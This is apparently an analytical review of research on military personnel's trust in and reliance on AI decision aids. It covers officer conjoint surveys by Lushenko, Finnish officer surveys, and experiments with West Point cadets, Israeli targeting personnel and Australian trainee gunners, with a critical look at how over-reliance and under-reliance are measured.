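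The researchers then ran a factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of questions that people tend to answer alike. If a questionnaire measures trust, the groups should make sense as parts of trust. The analysis produced four groups: one about whether the device functions and follows the mission plan, one about whether it is negligent or dangerous, one about how it compares with a soldier, and one that made little sense because it contained positive questions about trust but counted negatively. Mezzacappa and colleagues conclude that this version may not be a clear measure of trust. They attribute this partly to confusing questions, including some that asked two things at once.

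The sample may also have been too small. The analysis used answers from 67 soldiers across the force-on-force exercise, the integration event and the virtual environment. One of the HRI Scale Database's checks is whether a study has ten respondents for every question in the initial set, and by that standard 67 soldiers are enough for only six questions. A larger sample might have produced clearer groups, or shown more firmly that the questionnaire doesn't work.

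The laboratory also recorded what soldiers did. Researchers lived with units for a month, from before training on the new equipment until after the mock battles. They fixed audio recorders to the uniforms or packs of commanders and operators, clipped body cameras to the operators, and set up cameras on tripods. Recordings can show what a questionnaire misses, such as an operator who praises a drone and then sends a soldier to look anyway. But they take a long time to analyse, and in 2025 the team was still working through them.

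The live-fire event came closest to a test of calibration. The researchers divided the 18 drone users into three groups, which used the drone with different levels of success, so they could have seen whether trust followed performance. The exercise ended when all three drones were broken. The four-legged robot also malfunctioned, and only four of its six users could zero the weapon (adjust its sights) and complete a round of practice. Mezzacappa and colleagues call the broken drones "an important data point" on trust. The failures gave the soldiers evidence about the drones' trustworthiness, but not in the controlled way the researchers had planned.

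The 2025 paper describes methods and gives no trust scores from any of the six events. It says future funding will support a full interpretation of the data. In April 2025, the Center published Mellinger, Brooks and colleagues' *Guidebook for the Development and TEVV of LAWS to Promote Trustworthiness* for people who develop and test lethal autonomous weapons. It concentrates on the weapon's trustworthiness.

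### Counting good and bad reliance

Most behavioural measures also do not distinguish good reliance from bad. In the list that Ranes and colleagues use, an operator "complies" by following a recommendation, whether it is right or wrong, and "intervenes" by overriding the automation, even when it is accurate. To judge calibration, an evaluator has to know whether each piece of advice was correct. Rejecting correct advice is under-reliance, and following wrong advice is over-reliance.

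The method is simplest for a yes-or-no question, such as whether a vehicle is a launcher. The operator answers alone, sees the tool's answer, and then gives a final answer. If the operator's first answer matches the tool's, the final answer reveals little about trust, because the operator would probably have given it anyway. If the two answers differ, exactly one is right, and the final answer shows which one the operator believed.

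In an invented example, a tool contradicts an operator 200 times. The tool is right in 140 of these cases and wrong in 60.

| | Operator switches to the tool's answer | Operator keeps their own answer |
|---|---|---|
| Tool is right (140 cases) | 70 correct | 70 errors |
| Tool is wrong (60 cases) | 15 errors | 45 correct |

The operator switches in half of the cases where the tool is right and a quarter of those where it is wrong, so they can to some extent tell good advice from bad. A usage log would record only that they accepted the tool's advice in 85 of the 200 cases where it contradicted them, or 42.5 per cent. Someone who accepted the same share at random would make about 106 errors, while this operator makes 85.

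But an operator who always followed the tool would make only 60 errors, and one who never followed it would make 140. By this count, the operator relies on the tool too little and would do better to follow it every time. That conclusion assumes both kinds of error are equally bad. Following wrong advice might do ten times as much harm as rejecting right advice, perhaps because it leads to a strike on the wrong vehicle.

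| | Right advice rejected | Wrong advice followed | Total errors | Total cost at ten to one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| This operator | 70 | 15 | 85 | 220 |
| Always follow the tool | 0 | 60 | 60 | 600 |
| Never follow the tool | 140 | 0 | 140 | 140 |

Ignoring the tool is now the best policy and always following it is by far the worst, so the same operator now seems to trust the tool too much rather than too little.

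If following wrong advice does *c* times as much harm as rejecting right advice, the operator's total harm is 70 + 15*c*, compared with 60*c* for always following the advice and 140 for never following it. Always following does the least harm when *c* is below about 1.6, and never following does the least when *c* is above about 4.7. Between those values, the operator's own mixture of switching and refusing does less harm than either fixed rule. When *c* is 3, for example, the operator's total is 115, compared with 180 for always following and 140 for never following. The operator's behaviour is the same throughout, so nobody can call it well or badly calibrated without stating how much harm each error does.

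This measure requires evaluators to know the right answers, which they do in an experiment but often don't in a war. It also requires many disagreements between the tool and the operator. If they disagree on one case in ten, evaluators need 2,000 cases to collect 200 disagreements. Asking for a first answer also changes the work, since a real analyst often sees the software's mark before forming a view. And the four outcomes leave out the analyst's option of checking another source. An evaluator can record the decision after the check, but should then count the delay as a disadvantage, because the truck keeps moving towards the town during the check.

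How serious an error is also depends on which way the tool is wrong. A user who follows wrong advice may strike a furniture truck or let a launcher go, and a single weight for that error would treat the two outcomes as equal. Researchers who use this method to find out whether military users lean towards automation bias or algorithm aversion should therefore report the two directions of tool error separately. The weights have to come from the commanders who would answer for the strike or the escaped launcher, because statistics cannot supply them.

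## What officers say they need before they trust an AI system

Most trust questionnaires are for people who have already used a system. Armed forces also want to know in advance what would make officers willing to depend on one, while they can still change its design or the rules for its use. Senior officers' views matter especially because these officers influence which technologies a service develops and how it trains people to use them.

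In a conjoint experiment, people judge combinations of features, such as a system that is accurate but beyond human control, or one that is well regulated but less accurate. This is more informative than asking officers whether they value accuracy, human control and legal oversight, because most would probably say yes to all three.

### How a conjoint experiment works

Respondents in a conjoint experiment rate a series of profiles, which are short descriptions whose features vary at random. One profile might describe an airborne system that strikes targets very precisely with no human control. The next might describe a less precise ground system that collects intelligence with a person partly in control. These two differ in so many ways that comparing their ratings can't show which feature made the difference. Over hundreds of profiles, though, those with maximum precision will have about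 the same mix of platforms, purposes and controls as those with moderate precision, so any gap between their average ratings must come from precision or chance.

Researchers report the results in two ways. A marginal mean is the average rating of all profiles that share one level of a feature, such as maximum precision. An average marginal component effect is the change in the average rating when one feature moves from a chosen baseline to another level, while the other features vary as before.

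### The war college experiment

The main study of this kind among senior officers is Lushenko's *AI, trust, and the war room* (2026). Lushenko, a US Army lieutenant colonel who teaches at the Army War College, surveyed officers attending that college and the Naval War College in October 2023. Most were between 36 and 55, and the US military draws its generals and admirals from such officers.

The officers imagined a large war in which US Army forces adopt a new AI technology against a "peer adversary", a state of comparable strength. Each officer read nine profiles of the technology, which varied in nine features, and rated their trust in it from 1 (strong distrust) to 5 (strong trust). Lushenko rescaled the answers from 0 to 1, so one step on the original scale equals 0.25.

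| Feature | What varied | Effect on trust (0–1 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian deaths | From 0–2 upwards | −0.31 at the highest level |
| Precision | Moderate, substantial or maximum | +0.11 for maximum over moderate |
| Regulation | None, US or international | +0.09 to +0.10 for international over none |
| Autonomy | Manual, mixed or full | −0.09 for full over mixed |
| Purpose | Strikes, or tasks such as intelligence collection and protection | +0.07 for intelligence and +0.05 for protection, over strikes |
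| Contribution to the mission | Low, medium or high | +0.04 to +0.05 for high over medium |
| US soldiers saved | From 0–2 upwards | Positive from about 200; no clear effect for small numbers |
| Platform | Ground, air or space | No clear effect |
| Other countries using it | China, Russia, Turkey, France, Israel or Saudi Arabia | No clear effect |

Civilian deaths had by far the largest effect on trust. The highest death toll cut trust by about one and a quarter steps on the five-point scale and left the average at 0.47, just below the neutral midpoint of 0.5. Officers' trust also fell when a system killed more than about 20 civilians, however much it contributed to the mission. Some officers weighed the civilians harmed against the soldiers saved. One distrusted any system that could cause 1,000 to 2,000 civilian casualties to save at most two soldiers, but would accept civilian casualties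 if the system saved at least as many Americans.

The size of the effect depends partly on the range of death tolls the officers saw. Precision varied only between moderate and maximum. If some profiles had described a system that usually picks the wrong target, precision might have mattered as much as deaths. The table therefore doesn't show which feature officers care about most in general.

Average trust was 0.59 at moderate precision, 0.62 at substantial precision and 0.70 at maximum precision, so most of the gain came from the step from substantial to maximum. The officers trusted systems with mixed control (0.68 on average) more than fully autonomous ones (0.59) or manually operated ones. Full autonomy combined with strikes lowered trust by 0.12. One officer wanted accuracy above 95 per cent from strike systems "without a human to hold accountable".

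That comment may help explain why the officers trusted fully autonomous systems less. The experiment varied each feature independently, so these systems were, on average, as precise as the others and killed as many civilians. If trust were only an expectation about performance, autonomy should have made little difference. Perhaps the officers doubted that the stated precision would hold up without a person watching, or perhaps they wanted someone to answer for mistakes. The same explanations could apply to regulation, which raised trust even when stated performance was the same. Lushenko defines trust as a decision to use a technology because one expects it to perform reliably, but the ratings probably also reflect whether officers found its use acceptable.

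Lushenko's data support the conclusion that officers prefer some regulation to none. Lushenko emphasises international regulation in particular, but average trust was 0.67 under international regulation and 0.66 under US regulation, and the difference was not statistically significant.

Contrary to two of Lushenko's predictions, officers did not trust ground systems more than airborne or space-based ones, and they did not trust a technology more because China or Russia also used it. A few said that use by an adversary made them less confident, and one worried that China might have developed countermeasures. Average trust stayed around 0.65, or about 3.6 on the original five-point scale, whatever the platform and whichever other country used the technology. This suggests mild, conditional trust more than general scepticism.

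### How firm these findings are

The main text of the 2026 paper gives no sample size. In a January 2024 article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Lushenko reported "nearly one hundred" usable responses and more than 800 ratings. Each officer gave nine ratings, so the sample had between about 90 and 100 officers. Eight hundred ratings from 90 people carry less information than ratings from 800 people would, because one person's answers tend to resemble each other. The statistical analysis allows for this. The officers were a convenience sample, chosen because the researcher could reach them, and they don't represent the US military as a whole.

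The study has strengths too. Lushenko registered the plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards. The officers also rated one profile both before and after the main task, and their answers agreed 87 per cent of the time.

Some of the smaller effects are doubtful. Lushenko counts a result as significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 10 per cent of the time, while many researchers use 5 per cent. The experiment makes more than twenty comparisons with a baseline, so about two would pass the 10 per cent test even if no feature mattered. The effect of using AI for protection passes the 10 per cent test but not the 5 per cent one. The evidence is much stronger for the effects of civilian deaths, maximum precision and full autonomy, since chance alone would produce each of them less than one time in a thousand.

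Officers who favoured congressional approval for military AI rated their trust 0.14 higher, another result that is statistically significant only at the 10 per cent level. This is a correlation, because nobody can randomly assign officers' opinions about Congress. Officers who trust AI may be more comfortable with the institutions that oversee it.

A larger problem is that the 2026 paper presents the results as evidence about AI in strategic decisions, such as those that leaders make in a crisis, but the officers judged a scenario about an army technology in a war that had already begun, with features such as a platform and a strike mission. The Modern War Institute article presents the same survey as evidence about working with machines on the battlefield, which fits the scenario better. Lushenko argues that senior officers probably apply similar standards at every level of war, and suggests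 that anyone who disagrees repeat the survey with explicitly strategic scenarios. Until someone does, the results provide little evidence about whether a general would trust software that recommends how to respond to an ultimatum.

The date also matters because in October 2023 few officers could have used anything like the language models that armed forces now use to summarise intelligence and draft plans. The profiles do not mention these models or their typical faults, such as invented facts. An officer who accepts "maximum precision" as a description of a targeting system might not know what it would mean for a written assessment of an enemy's intentions.

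### Cadets and other armed forces

In November 2023 Lushenko repeated the experiment with nearly 500 cadets of the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which prepares American students to become officers. According to the Modern War Institute article, the cadets trusted AI more than the senior officers did. They were also more willing to work with systems that would misidentify more targets, particularly when those systems contributed most to the mission.

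Lushenko suggests that this difference may be generational. It could equally come from experience, since most cadets have never had to answer for a strike on the wrong target. A survey taken at a single date cannot separate the two explanations. If experience makes officers more demanding, today's cadets may come to share their commanders' standards, but if the difference is generational, they may keep their tolerance for error when they command.

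Lushenko and Sparrow (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets’ Attitudes About Future War*, question the common assumption that junior personnel will readily trust AI. The forms of warfare they consider include "minotaur" warfare, in which machines direct the people who fight. In the podcast *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*, recorded with Henschke, Lushenko says that cadets can be trained to trust minotaur warfare about as much as they now trust AI used for strategic decisions. Sparrow, in the same podcast, warns against deferring to young people because they grew up with computers, since familiarity can make people less critical of a technology than they should be.

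Finnish officers had more freedom to name their own conditions. For the 2026 conference paper *Officers' Perceptions on Cyberwarfare Enhanced with Artificial Intelligence*, Turunen and Keinonen surveyed students on Finland's General Staff Officer Course between 2023 and 2025. The 134 officers who answered were 69 per cent of those invited, and most had served for ten to fifteen years. They rated six statements, and about two-thirds chose to explain their answers in writing.

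Officers responded to the statement that they could rely directly on an AI-generated common operational picture, a shared display of where forces are and what they are doing. Many said they could trust it if the system had been tested enough, had proved reliable in practice and worked in a way they could understand. Some thought AI would make fewer mistakes than a single person when combining large amounts of data, but still wanted a person to interpret the result. Others were not ready to trust it yet but thought they might be later.

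A conjoint experiment can compare only the features it includes, and Lushenko's nine do not include testing, practical experience or an understandable method. The American results therefore do not show that these conditions matter less than precision or regulation. The Finnish survey shows which conditions officers mention when they explain their views, but not how much accuracy they would give up for a system they understood. It also can't show whether Finnish officers care about legal oversight as much as Americans do, because Turunen and Keinonen asked them to assume that the law was no obstacle and that other NATO members had approved something similar.

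The Finnish officers became more willing to see AI used widely. In autumn 2025, some responded to a statement that AI should be limited to routine data collection and monitoring. Most of them wanted forces to use AI as widely as possible, arguing that limits would only give adversaries an advantage. This shift may reflect who took the course that year as well as changing opinion. Throughout the surveys, many officers insisted that a human must remain responsible for lethal force.

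Evidence from other countries is of limited use. In 2019, researchers at the University of New South Wales surveyed Australian cadets about autonomous weapons. Turunen and Keinonen find that Australian, American and Finnish respondents all wanted people to stay involved in decisions, but caution that the surveys asked different questions of different kinds of respondents.

Lushenko also cites a British study as evidence that senior British officers judge AI by much the same factors as Americans. That study is about human augmentation, the use of science or technology to take a person's performance beyond normal human limits, rather than AI. In *Integrating Human Augmentation in the Defence Sphere*, Miron, Sattler and colleagues (2025) used focus groups and a web survey to ask 43 serving personnel how important they considered nine ethical principles, including informed consent and human dignity.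 Some of the principles, such as transparency and compliance with international law, could apply to AI too, but the study does not show what would make British officers trust a targeting system.

### Supporting a system without trusting it

Officers may want their service to adopt a system that they don't trust. In *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, Lushenko (2023) reports a separate experiment, also run in October 2023 at the same two colleges. Each officer read one scenario and rated their trust in the technology and their support for it from 1 to 5. The scenarios differed in whether AI made battlefield or strategic decisions and whether a human or a machine had oversight. A baseline group read a scenario that specified neither.

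Officers trusted and supported AI least when it was used for strategic decisions under machine oversight, with trust 18.8 per cent lower than in the baseline group and support 18.3 per cent lower. With human oversight, trust in strategic AI was 10.5 per cent below the baseline. Support for minotaur warfare, which puts machines in charge of battlefield decisions, was about 6.5 per cent higher than in the baseline group, and officers supported this use significantly more than they trusted it. Other researchers have found a similar "trust paradox" in American public opinion.

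Lushenko suggests that officers feel obliged to accept forms of warfare that conflict with their own preferences, because Army and Navy plans increasingly depend on such warfare. In the podcast with Sparrow and Henschke, Lushenko goes further and says the military has "enculturated" senior officers to support capabilities they do not trust. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment measured the gap between support and trust without testing what causes it.

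Lee and Zo (2017), in *Assimilation of military group decision support systems in Korea*, surveyed 248 current or former users of an army command information system. Of the factors they examined, institutional pressure had the strongest effect on how groups fitted the system into their work. The system was not AI as such, but the result suggests that military users may adopt software because their organisation expects them to, whatever they think of its quality.

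Officers can also have good reasons to support a system they don't trust. A commander might want the launcher-detection software because it searches more video than any team of analysts could, but still require a second source before every strike so that the procedure doesn't depend on the software being right. Another officer might support a weak system to gain experience before a better one arrives.

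Fear of falling behind is another reason officers support using AI. In the Finnish answers, officers who argued for wide use pointed to what adversaries would do, while those who explained when they would rely on AI pointed to testing and understanding. An enemy's purchase of a system may be a reason to buy one too, but it isn't evidence that the system works. This fits the conjoint result that adoption by China or Russia did not raise American officers' trust. In the 2023 experiment, however, officers who believed that other countries' use of AI compelled the United States to adopt it also tended to trust it more, perhaps because they were more enthusiastic about AI in general.

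Turunen and Keinonen conclude from the three countries' surveys that officers' trust grows as they understand how a system works, but in Lushenko's experiment, officers with more education trusted military AI less. Both findings could be true, because general education is not the same as knowledge of a particular system. An officer who learns how a system works may also find good reasons to distrust it.

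A military service that is introducing AI risks mistaking officers' support for trust. Officers may support a system in a planning meeting, but their units may then check every output or leave it switched off. Officers may also use the system because they have been ordered to, without reporting their doubts.

### What stated preferences can predict

Surveys like these are most useful for predicting decisions that resemble the survey. A senior officer reviewing a proposed system reads a description of its purpose, accuracy and controls, much like a profile in a conjoint survey, and has time to think about it. The results suggest that such officers would object more to a fully autonomous strike system than to an intelligence tool, and would want to know what rules govern either one.

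Officers' ratings of imaginary systems are a poor guide to what an analyst with four minutes to decide will do. The survey profiles state a system's precision and the number of civilians it kills as facts, while the analyst has to estimate how reliable the software is in the conditions of the moment. Lushenko acknowledges that the survey does not reproduce the lack of sleep and the anxiety of a crisis. Army aviators' ratings of automation they had just used did not predict their use of it, so ratings of an imaginary system are unlikely to predict use any better.

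To test whether survey answers predict behaviour, researchers could give officers a conjoint survey and later have them work with systems that differ in precision and autonomy, on tasks with known answers. If the officers who penalised autonomy most in the survey also caught more of an autonomous system's mistakes, the survey would be useful for predicting how well officers catch such mistakes. The American and Finnish researchers did not follow up with their respondents in this way.

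A preference can also rest on a mistaken belief about human performance. Many officers in these surveys want a person to keep control, partly because a person might notice when the machine is wrong. Only experiments on how people actually rely on these systems can test whether they do notice.

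## Do military users rely on AI too much or too little?

Air-defence crews have relied on automation both too much and too little. According to *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), failures in the Patriot missile system's automated tracking and identification contributed to two accidents that killed three people in 2003, when established practice favoured the automated settings. In 1988, the USS Vincennes's combat system correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that output and shot the aircraft down (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, *What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026).

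Accidents can't show whether over-reliance or under-reliance is more common, because they leave out the times when crews followed good advice or caught bad advice. Four recent experiments provide better evidence. Two used the same aircraft-identification task, one with civilians and the other with West Point cadets. In the third, Israeli military personnel judged proposed strikes, and in the fourth, Australian trainee officers decided whether to shoot.

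### Identifying aircraft with an adviser's help

Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults, about 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and used the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail to decide whether each aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. They practised on five pictures with no time limit and learned after each one whether they were right. They then did ten test rounds with a limit of 10 or 7 seconds, in which something hid part of the aircraft. In the five harder rounds, one of the three features was completely hidden.

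In most rounds, an adviser identified the aircraft after the participant's first answer, and the participant could then keep that answer or change it. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether they described it as extensively tested or still in testing, and whether its advice was right. Right and wrong advice were about equally common whatever the description, so the advice gave no real information about the aircraft, and participants had only the description to judge it by.

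Horowitz and Kahn also scored people's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it, and combined the scores into an index of AI background. When the adviser was an AI, people with the lowest index scores changed their answer an estimated 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for people with moderate scores and 16 per cent for those with the highest. When people were grouped by familiarity alone, the rate rose more sharply, from 19 to 29 per cent, then fell to 22. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it. In their interpretation, people who know nothing about AI tend to avoid it, people who know a little rely on it too much, and people who know a lot rely on it about as much as they should.

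The switching rates alone don't establish that, because they count good and bad switches alike. Horowitz and Kahn's analysis of people who scored below 60 per cent in practice provides better evidence. As AI background rose in this group, the share of switches that corrected a mistake rather than creating one rose from around 50 per cent to nearly 70 per cent. More knowledgeable people seem to have been better at choosing when to switch.

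The fall at the top of the curve is based on few of the 9,000 people surveyed. Only 25 correctly answered both questions that tested their knowledge of AI.

People's confidence in their own ability also affected how much they relied on the AI. Those who got every practice picture wrong switched their answers on AI advice more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those with perfect practice scores. Describing the AI as extensively tested made a substantial difference only to people who already trusted AI more than average.

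### Following wrong advice

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, 45 per cent of those invited. All were taking a compulsory course in international relations. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

Kahn and colleagues counted errors of over-reliance in the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice themselves. An error occurred when a participant changed a right answer to match wrong advice. Cadets did this in 3.9 per cent of the rounds analysed and civilians in 9.0 per cent.

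The paper also gives much higher figures, 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians. These come from a regression, a statistical model that adjusts for differences between the groups in age, sex, practice scores, AI background and trust in AI. They are higher mainly because the regression includes only rounds in which the AI gave wrong advice, while the lower percentages also count rounds with right advice, where this error is impossible. The AI was wrong about half the time, so leaving out the other rounds roughly doubles the rate.

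| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Rounds in which people switched to match wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Rounds with wrong advice, assuming half the total | about 258 | about 796 |
| Errors as a share of rounds with wrong advice | about 7.8% | about 18.0% |
| Adjusted estimate from the regression | 8.3% | 18.2% |

By either measure, cadets were less than half as likely as civilians to make a mistake by following the AI. Chance would not easily explain the gap, since the margins of error around the adjusted figures (4.4 to 12.1 per cent for cadets and 15.0 to 21.3 per cent for civilians) do not overlap.

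The reason the cadets did better is less clear. Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training in military decisions and in AI helped, though they acknowledge that they can't prove it. The cadets may instead have been better at identifying aircraft. They got 77 per cent of the practice pictures right, while the civilians got 52 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Many of the civilians may not have learned the task or tried very hard. People who are guessing have little reason to prefer their own answer to the adviser's, so switching would not show a particular tendency to defer to machines.

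The gap remains after the regression adjusts for practice scores. But five pictures are a crude test of skill. Someone who guesses every time has a 50% chance of getting at least three right, so the adjustment can't fully separate skilled people from lucky ones.

The civilian data also date from 2022, before most people had used an AI chatbot. Kahn and colleagues argue that this matters little because identifying an aircraft from its wings and tail does not depend on knowledge of technology. Their regression partly supports this, since AI background did not predict who followed wrong advice. But the same result is evidence against the idea that cadets did better because they knew more about AI. Other differences could also explain the cadets' results, such as general military training, the kind of person West Point admits, and how seriously a future officer takes a question about enemy aircraft.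 A comparison with American students of the same age, tested in the same month and trained until they could do the task, would narrow down the explanations.

Cadets also paid more attention to what the researchers told them about the adviser. They switched 8.5 per cent of the time when the adviser was described as extensively tested and 4.6 per cent when it was still in testing. For civilians the two rates were almost the same, at 11.7 and 11.4 per cent. (The paper's summary tables give overall switching rates about twice as high as those in its text, so the differences between conditions are more useful here than the exact levels.)

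Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of justified confidence, and it makes sense to give more weight to a well-tested adviser. In this experiment, though, the description was unrelated to how often the adviser was right. The cadets were responding to a claim about testing, and a false claim would presumably have influenced them just as much. Outside an experiment, responding this way is useful only if what they are told about testing is true.

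The cadets switched 6.5 per cent of the time when the adviser was an AI and 6.1 per cent when it was a human analyst, so when they followed wrong advice, they don't seem to have been deferring to a machine in particular.

### Rejecting right advice

Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 per cent of the rounds analysed and civilians in 45.1 per cent. They conclude that algorithm aversion was much more common than automation bias in both groups. They also conclude that whatever protected the cadets from following incorrect advice did not make them more willing to accept correct advice.

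These percentages probably don't measure aversion. The paper describes its analysis as covering only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. Because the advice was right or wrong at random, it should have contradicted people about half the time, however skilled they were. For the cadets, that would be about 260 rounds. But the reported total is 516, close to the expected total of about 524 for all easier rounds with AI advice (236 cadets, five rounds each, with AI advice in four of the nine conditions). The civilian total is also close to the expected number of all such rounds.

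The count of rejected correct advice therefore seems to include people who had the right answer from the start and kept it. If about 258 of the cadets' rounds had correct advice, the 229 "rejections" would be 89 per cent of them. It is much more likely that the cadets and the AI agreed in most of these rounds than that the cadets refused nine out of ten useful corrections.

The over-reliance figures do not have this problem, because people can switch to match wrong advice only if they first disagreed with it. But without knowing how often right advice contradicted a wrong first answer, one can't say how often cadets rejected help they needed, or which error they made more often. Kahn and colleagues warn that their measure can't distinguish distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer.

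Better evidence of reluctance to use AI comes from Israel. In *Black Box Warfare*, Shandler, Gross and Shereshevsky (2026) built a close replica of a decision-support system used in military targeting and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants decided whether to approve strikes using intelligence from either the AI system or human intelligence officers. According to the University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, the researchers wanted to know whether people would defer to AI because it seems objective and efficient, or prefer human analysts because of concerns about accountability and AI's limits.

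Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human officers, and the difference was largest when the strike was likely to cause heavy collateral damage. Summarizing the study in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) reports no evidence of automation bias but warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

More detailed information eliminated the gap between AI and human sources. According to the paper's abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), "explainable AI" features also led to more thoughtful evaluations of the AI's recommendations. A commenter on Schneier's post says that the scenarios in the second experiment included three pieces of source data. If only the second experiment had this detail, differences between the two groups of participants could account for some of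 the change. The same commenter notes that approval varied with traits unrelated to the quality of the intelligence, with men, political conservatives and people who felt more vengeful towards the adversary approving more strikes.

This study is closer to real targeting than the aircraft task because it used a realistic system, a large military sample and decisions about civilian lives. Its findings contrast with contested press reports that Israeli operators approved targets from the Lavender system within seconds, though people may take more care when they know researchers are watching.

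The lower approval rate for strikes advised by AI is not enough to show algorithm aversion or under-reliance. Approving fewer strikes on AI advice is an error only if the AI deserves as much trust as the analyst. An officer who demands more from a machine before a strike that may kill many civilians could be showing good judgement.

Officers can also rely too much on AI even if they prefer human analysts. Suppose an officer approves 90 per cent of the strikes that analysts recommend but only 80 per cent of those that an AI recommends. If 40 of every 100 AI recommendations are wrong, the officer will approve at least 20 wrong ones, because they reject only 20. Comparing approval rates between sources therefore can't show whether officers catch the AI's mistakes. To measure that, a study has to compare their decisions with the right answers.

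The added information made participants treat the two sources alike, which is an improvement if the details helped them tell good recommendations from bad ones. But if the details only made the AI more persuasive, officers could approve more bad strikes. Some research that Kahn and colleagues cite suggests that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can encourage misplaced trust.

### When AI labels make no detectable difference

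Users may also pay little attention to an AI's output. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues found signs of this when they tested 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy in August and September 2024 (*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*).

Participants played a gunner protecting soldiers on a reconnaissance mission with a weapon controlled remotely from a shelter 500 metres away. Each watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds. In one set of clips, a stranger in civilian or military clothes came out of a cabin and approached the soldiers with a rifle or a camera. In the other, a man or woman walked past with a gun or a phone. Participants aimed and fired with a mouse. Their orders allowed them to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent, so shooting someone with a camera or phone was wrong.

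Some clips had correct labels, some had incorrect ones and some had none. The labels imitated object-recognition software, which draws a box around an item and names it. Neither the presence of labels nor their accuracy had a statistically significant effect on whether participants made the right decision. What the stranger carried did, and so did the stranger's gender in the second set.

Dobos and colleagues conclude that the trainees relied mostly on what they could see for themselves. They suggest that people may prefer their own senses to an unfamiliar technology, even when they believe it is probably accurate. They add that warning participants that the labels could be wrong may have led some to ignore them completely.

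It would have been reasonable for the trainees to ignore the labels. The study's design made incorrect labels about as common as correct ones, and a label that is wrong half the time does not help anyone tell a rifle from a camera. The result is therefore weak evidence of algorithm aversion, because the trainees were not rejecting advice more accurate than their own judgment.

The experiment may also have been too small to detect a useful effect. Dobos and colleagues do not report a calculation of statistical power, the chance that a study will detect an effect of a given size, but a rough calculation is possible from their standard errors, which indicate how uncertain each estimate is. The 81 trainees made 972 decisions, but the researchers analysed them in four parts, one for each combination of the two sets of clips and two video resolutions.

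The most precise of the four analyses covers the cabin clips at higher resolution, where the standard error for correct labels is 0.21. A study generally has an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect that is about 2.8 times the standard error. Participants decided correctly in a typical clip of this kind about 70 per cent of the time, so correct labels would have had to raise that to about 81 per cent for the experiment to have that chance. At lower resolution, they would have had to raise it from about 47 to 67 per cent. The experiment would probably have missed an improvement of five percentage points, which could save lives.

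In the clips where someone walked past, participants were right about 95 per cent of the time, with little variation, so correct labels could not have helped much. There was much more room for improvement in the cabin clips. If the published estimates come from an ordinary choice model, they imply that at higher resolution trainees made the right decision about 93 per cent of the time when the stranger had a rifle, but usually shot a stranger who had a camera, making the right decision only about 29 per cent of the time. Accurate labels could have prevented many of those mistakes, but the data make a very large benefit in these clips unlikely. The trainees may not have believed the labels, or they may have seen a stranger approaching their colleagues and fired without looking at the labels.

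### Why over-reliance may still be the greater danger

Shereshevsky argues that legal and ethical scholars often assume automation bias in targeting without evidence, and that repeating the assumption could turn it into conventional wisdom. The experiments support this criticism. None found that military users preferred a machine's advice to a person's, and the cadets followed wrong advice less often than civilians did.

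But these experiments leave out the conditions in which people who worry about over-reliance would most expect it, so their worry is consistent with all of the results. One such condition is a tool that is almost always right. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with aids whose accuracy stayed very high than with aids whose accuracy varied. In the aircraft and Australian experiments, the AI was wrong about half the time. No military would knowingly field such a tool, and anyone who used it for long would learn not to depend on it.

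More accurate software can make users worse at catching its remaining mistakes. Suppose an analyst's software issues 50 alerts a day and is right 99 times in 100. The analyst will meet one error every two days on average, and nearly every check will confirm the alert. After a few months, checking will seem like a waste of time.

Total harm may still fall, however, even if users are much less vigilant with a more accurate tool. If a tool is wrong 10 per cent of the time and users catch 80 per cent of its errors, two errors in every 100 outputs get through. If a better tool is wrong 1 per cent of the time and users catch only 10 per cent of the errors, fewer than one in 100 gets through. The danger is greatest when the tool's accuracy suddenly drops, for instance because the enemy has changed its methods, and users who have stopped checking don't notice.

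The experiments were also short. The West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes, including the questions about AI, and the Australian trainees watched about four minutes of video. Complacency and loss of skill would take much longer to develop. Dobos and colleagues describe the fear of "moral deskilling", in which soldiers who regularly leave hard judgements to a machine gradually lose the ability to make them. They also describe "moral buffering", in which people follow a machine partly because they can share the blame with it if things go wrong, but participants in a laboratory experiment have little blame to share.

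Time pressure is another concern. The aircraft task limited each look to a few seconds, but participants had nothing else to do. *The Triage Trap* (Talbert, 2026) describes a situation in which an AI highlights a single building on a crowded targeting screen when aircraft have only minutes of fuel left. Talbert worries that the highlighting in effect narrows the commander's options before the commander begins to weigh them. A commander could examine the highlighted building carefully and still never think about the others.

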